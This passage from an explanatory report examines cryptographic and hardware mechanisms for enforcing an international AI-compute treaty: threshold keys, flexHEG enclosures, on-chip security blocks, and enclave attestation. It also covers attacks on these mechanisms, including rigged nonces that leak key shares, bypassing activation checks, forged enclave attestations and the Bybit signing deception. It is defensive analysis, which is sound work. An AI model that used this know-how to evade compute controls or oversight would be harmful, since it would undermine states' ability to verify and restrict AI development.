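4. **Unmasking.** Dividing 81 by 13 gives the secret. Modulo 103 this is the same as multiplying by 8, because 13 × 8 = 104 leaves a remainder of 1. The answer is 81 × 8 = 648, which leaves 30.

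The device computes the mask by raising 8¹¹ to the power 3, and the states get the same mask by, in effect, raising 8³ to the power 11. The device never needs the 11, and once it erases the 3 it can't open its own record. The states' partial results reveal the mask for this record only. In practice the sealed number would be a fresh key for an ordinary cipher, which encrypts the full record.

If State 3 sends a wrong partial result, the states get the wrong mask. Das, Ren and Yang explain in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH* that each keyholder's public share lets others check its contribution. State 3's public share is 76, which is 8⁹ modulo 103, and it can give a zero-knowledge proof that it raised 100 to the same exponent to get 93.

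Basic ElGamal also lets a dishonest state disguise a record. Anyone can multiply the first number of a pair by 8 and the second by the public key, 23. This turns (100, 81) into (79, 9), which looks unrelated but still contains 30. State 3 could slip this copy of a secret record into a batch of harmless ones that the others had agreed to open. A stronger scheme by Victor Shoup and Rosario Gennaro prevents this by requiring every record to carry a proof that only someone who knows the record's random exponent can produce. State 3 doesn't know the disguised copy's exponent, so it can't produce the proof, and the other states would refuse to decrypt the copy.

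Many security proofs for threshold decryption assume that an attacker chooses which keyholders to corrupt before the protocol starts. A spy agency would more likely choose each target using what it learned from the last. Das and colleagues prove that modified versions of both schemes are secure against an attacker who adapts in this way. Their version of basic ElGamal changes only how the states decrypt, so a device could still encrypt in the ordinary way.

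A large quantum computer would break all of these schemes. The quantum-resistant method described earlier for sealed records also keeps the secret out of the device, but the device needs an up-to-date list of the keyholders and their threshold. With ElGamal, it needs only one public key.

### Logs, firmware and activation codes

Threshold decryption, which controls who can read a record, is best suited to sealed logs. Suppose a flexHEG records every training run and seals the record at once. If its owner breaks open the enclosure a year later, the old records are still unreadable. Tampering beforehand is more dangerous, because an altered device could copy the data before sealing it or seal a false record, and threshold decryption would prevent neither.

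The states could keep a chip's firmware encrypted and release the key only when they agreed, since the chip can't run firmware that it can't decrypt. This protection could fail if the unencrypted firmware leaked. Petrie and Aarne consider a similar design, in which tampering destroys the key that a chip needs to read its firmware or its tuning data (settings matched to the hardware). They warn that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

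Secrecy also conflicts with inspection. The states want to examine the code that enforces the treaty, and the designers of flexHEGs want to publish it. Once five governments have inspected the firmware, they all have it, so it can't serve as the missing secret. That secret would have to be something else the chip needs, such as the manufacturer's own low-level code, and the states would then have to accept code that they couldn't all read.

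If the chip compares an activation code with a stored value and then switches itself on, an attacker can bypass the comparison. This attack doesn't help if the code instead decrypts tuning data that the chip needs to give correct results. The factory could encrypt each chip's tuning data under the joint key, and a quorum would decrypt it for one chip at a time. This is most useful if the data differ from chip to chip, because a leak then unlocks only one chip.

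The states can't withdraw a secret after releasing it. An owner who captures an activation code can enter it again after the treaty has collapsed. A time limit doesn't solve this, because some circuit has to stop the chip when the time runs out, and tampering could disable that circuit. Logs can't be made secret again either. If a 4-of-5 quorum opens a record to settle an accusation that proves false, the rivals have still read it.

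A device can do many things without a secret. A seismometer can measure ground motion without one, and an AI chip needs only power and data to multiply numbers. States could control who runs a particular model by encrypting its weights, but this wouldn't stop anyone from training a new model from scratch. To restrict computation in general, they have to build a hard-to-remove check into the hardware.

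### Thousands of checks on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes removing the single point of attack by building thousands of small, independent checks, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as routing data or doing some of the chip's addition. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

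A security block works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it refuses to do its job.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, its nonce, and the chip's owner sends this to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
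5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops until it gets another licence.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The design stops chips by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a hidden chip that is disconnected from the internet.

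The chip enforces the licence by checking it in many separate blocks. The licence contains nothing that the chip needs for its calculations, and the main design stores no secret on the chip that an attacker could extract. An attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Disturbing the power supply is unlikely to defeat the checks in thousands of blocks at once, especially if they run at random moments. Editing the circuits is also difficult, because an advanced chip's features are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve.

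Petrie mainly considers an adversary that is a secret project with a billion dollars and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 per chip, so the design has to make each chip expensive to alter. An attacker who physically bypasses the checks has to repeat the work on every chip, but one who obtains a secret that all chips share has to do so only once. A design flaw in the blocks would remove this advantage of the checks, so Petrie recommends mixing several independently designed types of block.

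One of the alternatives uses no cryptographic algorithm. The factory gives a block 10,000 secret bits and the authoriser keeps a copy. Each month the block requests 50 of them at random. After about 100 licences in five years, an eavesdropper might know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year. This too is a check, and an attacker who reads the block's memory can issue licences for that block.

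Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A flexHEG's enclosure is easier to harden, but its one guarantee processor is a single point of failure. The two designs could reinforce each other, since an attacker would have to open the enclosure before attacking the blocks.

Petrie suggests that a quorum of independent parties should hold the authorisation keys, but joint control would be harder to run here than for firmware. The estimate of 36 trillion licences assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day. That is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials couldn't inspect that many, so each state would have to sign with an automatic system connected to a network. The states could sign long lists of nonces instead, but each block would then need extra circuits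 to confirm that its nonce was on the list.

The nonces are also a problem for data centres that isolate their chips. A one-way link can bring in an ordinary licence, but this design requires sending out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data as well. The owner might worry that the chip was hiding secrets in that data.

### Getting the right key into the device

A device's check on commands enforces the states' joint control only if the device uses the correct public key and no other. A manufacturer that secretly replaces that key with its own, or adds its own beside it, can command the device without the states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that states have to verify both that the hardware matches its claimed design and that the design has no backdoors.

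Petrie would hardwire the key into the chip's circuits. Every chip made from that design would then carry the same key, and nobody could alter it later by mistake or on purpose. The states couldn't replace the key either, so they couldn't shut out a former quorum that had kept its old shares. For the flexHEG design, Aarne and Petrie envisage configuring the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly, and later updates can change the list.

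Before installation, each state should compare the key in the factory's equipment with the key it signed when the states created it. Inspectors can then test a finished device by sending it one correctly signed command and another signed with a different key. The device should accept only the first. This test would reveal a wrong key but not an extra one, because inspectors can't try every key that a manufacturer might have added.

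To find an extra key, the states have to look inside the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand, and taking some of these apart to image their chips in detail. If 1,000 devices contain a hidden key, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to over 99% if 5,000 devices do, but is only 1% if ten do. Sampling is therefore a good defence against cheating that needs many chips, but not against the theft of a model, which may need only one.

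The sample is more informative if the key is hardwired, because all chips made from one design should be identical. If workers load keys during assembly, a correct key in one device is weaker evidence that the next device has one too. Aarne and Petrie recommend placing cameras and representatives of each major bloc in the factories, and shipping devices in tamper-evident packaging. Customers would receive randomly assigned devices, so a state couldn't arrange to buy the ones it had altered.

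The states also need to know the public half of each device identity key. Bellovin raises a similar question about how a nuclear lock that generates its own key can get that key to only the right people. The problem is easier for a verification device because the public half needn't be secret. The states only have to prevent anyone from substituting another key.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of device keys, and outsiders could compare the tables. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 flexHEGs and its table contains 10,001 keys. The extra key might belong to an ordinary computer that can sign any report its owner likes. The computer could also receive secrets, because flexHEGs look up one another's keys before they exchange encrypted data. The other monitors would never have seen this computer, so its key would be missing from their tables.

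Matching tables don't prove that a private key exists only inside its device, because every table would list the correct public key even if someone else had the private key. A supplier could build a chip whose "random" numbers it can predict, then work out the private key without access to the device and forge the device's reports.

### Splitting the device's own key

Governments can't approve every report that a device signs, but chips from different states could do so automatically. Suppose the United States, China and a third state each supply a guarantee processor for the same enclosure. At assembly, the three processors use distributed key generation to create a joint identity key that any two of them can use to sign. Each processor then checks the data and contributes to a threshold signature. Researchers have split keys across many chips in experiments. FROST's two rounds of messages,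 which take days by courier, would take a fraction of a second across a circuit board.

A supplier that could predict its own chip's random numbers would then learn only one share, and would need a second to forge a report. But each processor must inspect the data itself. If two of them signed whatever the third sent, a flaw in the third would be enough to produce a false report.

The device therefore needs several complete processors. Aarne and Petrie discuss a design in which two rival blocs each supply one, and the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. They write that an increase in security costs, for example from 5% to 10%, needn't rule out the proposal. By the same reckoning, three processors would bring the cost to about 15%. There would also be more parts that could fail, and nobody can open the enclosure to repair them.

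The rule for combining the processors raises the same problem as a quorum of states. If there are two processors and both must agree, either bloc could build one that stops working on command, shutting down its rival's chips. Petrie and Aarne mention three processors with two-out-of-three voting, so that the other two would outvote a single sabotaged processor. Two suppliers working together could still forge reports or stop the device.

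All the processors depend on the same enclosure. Aarne and Petrie note that all sides must trust it, because it protects the mechanism that compares the processors' outputs. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Signed reports depend less on the comparison mechanism, since a report with too few contributions has no valid signature, and anyone outside can see this. But the enclosure also protects the wires that bring in the data. If an attacker uses those wires to feed all three processors the same false data, the processors will produce a valid signature on a false report.

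Splitting the key also gives limited protection against the device's host, because all the shares are in one box. Someone who can open it and read one chip may be able to read the others. The chips could refresh their shares every few minutes, so that an attacker would have to read two chips between refreshes. Different chip designs would also help, since the same attack might not work on both.

For reports, it would be simpler to give each processor its own identity key and have the device send three separate signatures, much like the separate authentication channels in Simmons's solution for treaty data. If one processor did not sign, the states would know which state it belonged to. Splitting the key makes more sense for encrypted data sent to the device, such as a model's weights. With threshold decryption, no processor could decrypt the data alone. The AI chip still has to receive the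 weights in readable form to run the model, so the enclosure must protect them from then on.

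## How far must states trust the hardware that holds each share?

### A state's own machine and everyone else's

Each state keeps its share of the command key, or its own national key, on a signing machine, usually a hardware security module (HSM). The state has to trust that this machine doesn't leak the key, that outsiders can't predict its random numbers, and that it signs only what the operator approved. If any of these is false, someone else may be able to sign in the state's name.

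A state needs to trust the other states' machines far less than its own. Under a 3-of-5 rule, even if State 2's machine is badly built and a spy agency already has its share, the command key is safe as long as no single adversary controls three of the five machines. If a faulty machine produces a bad partial signature, anyone can detect it by checking the signature against that machine's public share. States therefore don't have to approve one another's equipment.

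A government may well prefer to build its own hardware. Aarne and Petrie point out that manufacturers usually design commercial security chips to resist weaker attackers than a treaty would face, and that buyers cannot easily judge how secure the chips are. They also cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American standards, including one for a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. A signing machine needs only a modest chip, so a country without a leading chip industry could make one, but a home-made design gets less outside testing.

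No state can tell from its own machine whether the others would fail independently. As calculated earlier, an HSM model shared by three of five states can cancel most of the benefit of a threshold, and a shared software library can do the same. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes similar problems in commercial systems. Companies that look after cryptocurrency often split a signing key across several HSMs, but one company installs and maintains them all, and customers can't check how it does this. Even separate operators may buy from the same manufacturer, because only a few companies make secure hardware. To find out what they share, governments would have to compare lists of their chips, software and contractors. A spy could use these lists to choose targets, so governments might show them only to a small joint team.

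### How a chip can leak a share through its random numbers

A rigged chip can leak its state's share even if the signing machine is kept offline, because the signatures have to leave the building. In the earlier example, State 1 had the share 16, picked the nonce 3 and answered the challenge 4 with the partial signature 14. Suppose the chip had calculated the 3 from a secret that its manufacturer also knows. If the manufacturer intercepts that one partial signature, it can recalculate the 3, subtract it from 14 and divide by 4, which gives 7 modulo 17. Dividing again by State 1's public coefficient, 10, gives the share, 16.

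These nonces look random to anyone who doesn't know the manufacturer's secret, so statistical tests won't expose them. FROST's use of two nonces doesn't protect State 1's share if the chip generates both this way. Other states' nonces don't protect it either, because only State 1's own nonces hide its share.

A subtler chip could generate random nonces but choose among them. If it tries about 256 and uses one whose public commitment ends in the next eight bits of the share, each signature reveals one byte of the share, and 32 signatures reveal all of it. In 1983, Simmons described ways to hide messages in signatures, which he called subliminal channels.

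Random number generators also fail by accident. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which faulty generators in smartcards let researchers break 184 keys from Taiwanese citizens' digital certificates.

Distributed key generation is less exposed than signing. State 1's share is the sum of 7 from its own line, 11 from State 2 and 15 from State 3. A manufacturer that can predict State 1's line learns only the 7. But if the same chip generated the key that decrypts State 1's incoming messages, the manufacturer may be able to read the 11 and the 15 too.

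A state can protect its nonces by adding a checking chip from a different manufacturer:

1. The signing chip picks a number, say 8, and shows the checking chip the corresponding public value, 8⁸, which is 61 modulo 103.
2. The checking chip picks 12 at random and sends it to the signing chip.
3. The signing chip must use the sum, 20, which is 3 modulo 17, as its nonce. The checking chip computes 61 × 8¹², which leaves 100, and releases the signing chip's commitment only if it is 100.

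A manufacturer that can predict the 8 doesn't know the 12. The signing chip can't steer the result either, because it had to show the 61 before it saw the 12. With FROST, the chips would do this for both nonces. The checking chip never learns the share, so the share leaks this way only if both chips are dishonest and their makers cooperate. The signing chip could still leak a little information by faking a crash on certain sums, so operators should investigate a chip that fails often.

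Hardware faults can also expose a share. Trail of Bits' *A trail of flipping bits* (2023) explains how an attacker who can flip single bits of a stored private key can recover it from the faulty signatures, even if the key has been split with Shamir's method. Suppose a fault flips the last binary digit of State 3's share from 1 to 0, changing the share from 9 to 8. State 3's coefficient is 8, so the quorum in effect signs with the key 11 − 8 = 3. The signature fails against the real public key, 23, but passes against 8³, which is 100. An outsider who tests both possible flips, 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, learns that the digit was 1. State 3's machine can prevent this by checking each partial signature against State 3's public share before sending it.

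### A signing machine made of 120 smartcards

Mavroudis and colleagues built a signing machine, Myst, on the assumption that some of its chips are malicious and nobody can tell which. Myst splits each key among chips from different manufacturers. The prototype board holds 120 smartcards in 40 groups of three, and each card in a group comes from a different manufacturer. A separate chip carries messages between the cards and the outside world. Because this chip could also be malicious, the cards sign their messages and encrypt the confidential ones.

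The cards in a group create a key by distributed key generation, with each card committing to its public part as in Pedersen's protocol. Before signing, a computer collects nonce commitments from the cards. It then sends the message to all the cards, which respond without needing to communicate with one another.

The extra security adds little time. A decryption takes 119 milliseconds and a signature 517, and using up to ten cards instead of one adds less than 1%, because the cards work in parallel. Creating a key takes about 0.3 seconds longer with three cards than with one, because the cards have to exchange messages. Together, all 40 groups can sign 77 times or decrypt 315 times a second.

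Every card in a group has to take part. Mavroudis and colleagues could have chosen a lower threshold, which would have changed what a group of three can withstand:

| Rule within the group | Colluding cards that still can't get the key | Cards that can refuse without stopping the group |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 |

The design uses 3-of-3 sharing because operators can easily notice and replace a card that stops working, but a card that leaks is harder to detect. The key stays secret even if all three makers are dishonest, provided they don't all work together. In case cards wear out, a group can use a form of resharing to give other groups shares of the key while keeping its own. If all 40 groups hold the key, it remains usable after 39 fail. But any one maker could sabotage all 40, because each group contains one of its cards.

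Splitting a key inside each machine helps even if states share suppliers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an adversary has corrupted any given maker. If five states each buy an ordinary HSM from a different maker, the adversary gets a 3-of-5 quorum in about 1 case in 1,000. If all five use machines like Myst with the same three makers, the adversary gets the shares only by corrupting all three, which happens in 1 case in 8,000. But a single corrupt maker could stop all five states' machines at once, and the chance that at least one of the three is corrupt is about 14%. States could reduce this danger by using different sets of three makers.

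A state shouldn't copy the Myst prototype exactly. Mavroudis and colleagues proved their signature scheme secure only for a constant number of signatures, and it lacks the binding factor that FROST uses to prevent forgeries when many signing commands are open at once. FROST would be a safer choice for the cards. The design also relies on an operator to pick diverse cards and on honest software, since all the cards run essentially the same program. A hacked computer that is authorised to use Myst can't extract the key, but it can get any message signed.

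### Signal's three enclaves

The messaging service Signal splits secrets across different makers' hardware on a much larger scale. Users who lose their phones can recover their account data with a short PIN. A PIN is easy to guess, so the system has to limit attempts without letting Signal's staff read the data.

*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, Signal's key recovery system, which relies on secure enclaves. These are protected areas of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. An enclave can produce an attestation, a signed report of the code it is running. SVR3 splits each user's secret among Intel SGX enclaves at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves at Google and Nitro enclaves at Amazon. Each enclave deletes its share after a fixed number of PIN attempts.

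Recovery needs all three types of enclave, so an attacker who takes over two types and the clouds that run them still can't reconstruct a secret. If one type fails, nobody can recover anything from that deployment. Signal accepts this because most users still have their phones, which can store the secret again elsewhere. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and a recovery takes about a third of a second. When the paper appeared, Signal had released part of the system to millions of users.

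Connell and colleagues assume that manufacturers fix security holes quickly, so an attacker will rarely have working attacks on all three types of hardware at once. In the full version of their paper, they adjust this assumption to say that the attacker must not break all three between two changes of a user's secret. This resembles the limit on thefts between refreshes of a state's shares.

Signal sets up all three deployments itself, which would normally make it a single point of failure, since a dishonest employee could load software that copies the secrets. Users' phones therefore check each enclave's attestation before sending it anything. This protection fails if someone can forge an attestation.

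### What the attacks on enclaves broke

In 2025 KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that extracts data from Intel SGX and AMD SEV enclaves. It uses a small circuit board that costs less than 50 euros and sits between the processor and the memory. The attack leaves no trace and needs only limited access to the server's motherboard, which a maintenance worker might have.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used less than $1,000 of equipment to attack newer servers. An earlier estimate for this kind of setup was about $170,000. The attacks required physical access and control of the operating system. On a fully updated Intel machine, they extracted a key used to authenticate its attestations, and could then produce valid reports for programs running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected AI chips with an attestation from a different computer,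 and extracted signing keys from an AMD enclave.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that needed only $159 of parts, one brief visit to the server and control of its software. The researchers used it to read protected data and forge an attestation on Intel's TDX system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's system was more limited.

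Intel (2025) repeated that such attacks are outside the scope of what its products protect against, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the decision to have processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. Changing that requires new hardware, which Sakurai doesn't expect soon.

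An attacker with physical access could use a single type of attack against both Intel and AMD enclaves and expose two of the three parts of an SVR3 secret, so the two enclaves are not independent barriers. None of these attacks targeted Amazon's Nitro, but Amazon both designed Nitro and runs the data centres that house it. An attacker would also have to get into Microsoft's and Google's data centres. That would stop most criminals, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a government could compel a company to give it access.

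Vendor diversity still helps against flaws in one company's design, and researchers published several such flaws in AMD's enclaves in 2026. StackWarp could recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that forged attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret behind the attestation keys of one processor generation. All three attacks use software and need no physical access to the machine. None of them would have exposed a share held in an Intel enclave.

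Even a flawless enclave requires trust in its maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists what users have to take on faith, including that AMD put no backdoors in the chip and keeps its root keys safe. China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word on either point.

A state can still use an enclave to protect its share from hackers, though a dedicated chip that keeps the share in internal memory avoids the weakness that these memory attacks exploit. But an enclave's attestation shouldn't convince rivals that a state's machine is working as agreed, because the state has unlimited physical access to it. Sakurai proposes that organisations certify the individual processors in their guarded buildings, so that users can tell where a machine is. This assumes that the organisation won't attack its own machines, which rival states can't assume of each other.

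### The Bybit theft

Secure keys are little use if the people who control them don't know what they are signing. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, more than twice what Ronin lost, from a wallet that required several people's signatures. The attackers didn't steal any of the signers' keys.

Bybit's signers prepared transactions on a web page run by Safe, the wallet's supplier. The attackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it behaved differently for Bybit. The signers saw a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they signed replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. Their signing devices showed the transaction in a form that was hard to interpret, so they relied on the page. Investigators hired by Bybit, including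 Verichains, found that the attackers removed the malicious code from the page about two minutes after the theft.

The signers held separate keys, but they all relied on the same web page to show them what they were signing. A treaty secretariat would create the same weakness if it sent five governments both the commands and the software for displaying them. A quorum could then approve malicious firmware for a verification device while believing it was renewing a licence.

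Each state therefore needs an independent display. The signing machine should have its own screen and show the command by decoding the exact bytes it is about to sign, rather than repeating a description that arrived with them. The display software should come from the state itself, or at least not from the secretariat or a supplier that other states use.

A bug in the decoder could still mislead the operator, so a separate offline machine should decode the same bytes using software written by a different team. Officials would compare the device type, version number, expiry date and firmware hash on the two screens. Each machine should reject any command it can't fully decode. In Bybit's wallet, a routine transfer and a command to replace the wallet's program used the same general format. A treaty should require clearly different formats for licences, firmware updates and key lists, and the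 operator should have to select the type of command before loading it.

A correct hash on the display does not show what the firmware does. States can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Each government can then inspect the source code, build the firmware on its own computers and compare the hash of the result with the one on the screen. If someone had added a hidden function to the secretariat's file, the hashes would differ. The compiler, which turns source code into firmware, could still be tampered with so that it inserts the same flaw into every government's copy. To detect this, at least one state should rebuild the compiler from its source code using an unrelated compiler, and check that the rebuilt version produces the same firmware.

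These checks suit firmware, which governments can examine for weeks. If a machine signs thousands of licences automatically, nobody will read the screen. Such a machine should use a separate key that devices accept only for licences, and it should enforce fixed limits, such as a maximum licence term of 90 days.

### Hardware that restrains its owner

A state that takes these precautions can protect its own key without trusting its rivals' machines. One proposal for flexHEGs would require that trust. As described earlier, some states might agree to stricter rules for AI chips while secretly signing an extension of the old rules for a hidden data centre. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a flexHEG guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and would not sign conflicting updates. They leave the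 details to further research.

Suppose State 2's processor signs the new firmware as number 41 and a licence as number 42. If State 2 then secretly signs an extension of the old rules, that signature is number 43, and the processor's next public signature is number 44. The other states notice the gap and demand to see number 43. State 2 can't sign something harmless as number 43 to show them instead, because the processor never uses a number twice.

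This works only if no copy of the key exists outside the processor. The processor would have to generate the key itself, and State 2 couldn't keep a backup, because a second copy could sign another number 43. If the processor broke, State 2 would lose its key, and the others would have to sign a new key list.

State 2 must also be unable to extract the key, even though the processor is in its own building and it can spend years trying. The other states would therefore have to trust State 2's hardware after all. A purpose-built enclosure should be far harder to defeat than a commercial enclave, but State 2 needs to succeed only once, whereas a state would have to break thousands of AI chips to cheat on a large scale.

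States would want a say in who builds the processor. If State 2 builds it, its rivals will suspect a hidden way to sign twice. If the rivals build it, State 2 will suspect that it leaks the key or can fail on command. Aarne and Petrie consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's AI chips, since each would want an enclosure that the other can't open. They don't think this would work for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw that restricted the other side's chips.

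Threshold signatures could separate the two jobs. State 2 could split its national key under a 2-of-2 rule between its own chip and a numbering chip built by its rivals. The rivals couldn't sign alone, and every signature by State 2 would use up a number. To stop State 2 from opening the numbering chip, the states could keep all such chips in one building, with guards from every member. Each state's own chip would stay in its capital, so a host country that seized the building wouldn't get a complete key. States would then have to trust the guards instead of an enclosure, and governments have more experience judging guards. But a numbering chip could still block its state from signing, and the host could block everyone.

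### Public logs

A public log of signatures could make double signing visible without hardware that restrains its owner. Web browsers already rely on a similar system, in which companies that certify websites record their certificates in append-only logs so that others can spot false certificates. Anyone can add entries to these logs, but nobody can remove them. Dauterman and colleagues propose logs of this kind for the software in distributed systems, and say clearly that the logs detect misbehaviour rather than prevent it.

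A state that secretly signs an extension won't publish it voluntarily, so the chips would have to reject any command without proof that it is in the log. The log's operator could publish a hash of all the entries, perhaps every few hours, and independent witnesses could sign it. A chip would check those signatures and a short proof that the hash covers the command.

A dishonest operator might keep two logs, one for the public and one for the hidden data centre. If there are five witnesses and a chip requires four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both logs, by the same overlap rule as for updates and extensions. This may add no protection if the witnesses are the five keyholders, because three states already have to break their word under the earlier rule of unanimity for new firmware and three signatures for an extension. Outside witnesses, such as smaller states or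 universities, would help more. They would only confirm that everyone saw the same log, not judge whether a rule was wise. However, any two of the five witnesses could block all commands by refusing to sign.

The log can also expose hidden chips if each licence names the chip it is for. A state that had reported 60 chips lost in transit couldn't renew their licences without the other states noticing. A general extension for all chips wouldn't expose the hidden ones, but the extension itself would still appear in the log. If chips waited three days before obeying a new entry, the other states would have time to object or to sign a command cancelling the extension.

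States could also punish double signing through the signature system. In 2014, Bertram Poettering and Douglas Stebila proposed signatures that reveal the signer's private key if the signer signs two different messages under the same label, such as a serial number. Reusing a Schnorr nonce also exposes the key, as described earlier, so devices could require a fixed nonce for each serial number.

The two signatures would prove the state's guilt even without revealing its key. Revealing the key would give outsiders one of the keys they need for a quorum, so it may be better to apply the penalty to a separate key that can't sign commands, such as one that controls a financial deposit. Either penalty works only if someone finds both signatures, and one of them may exist only in a data centre that the other states don't know about.
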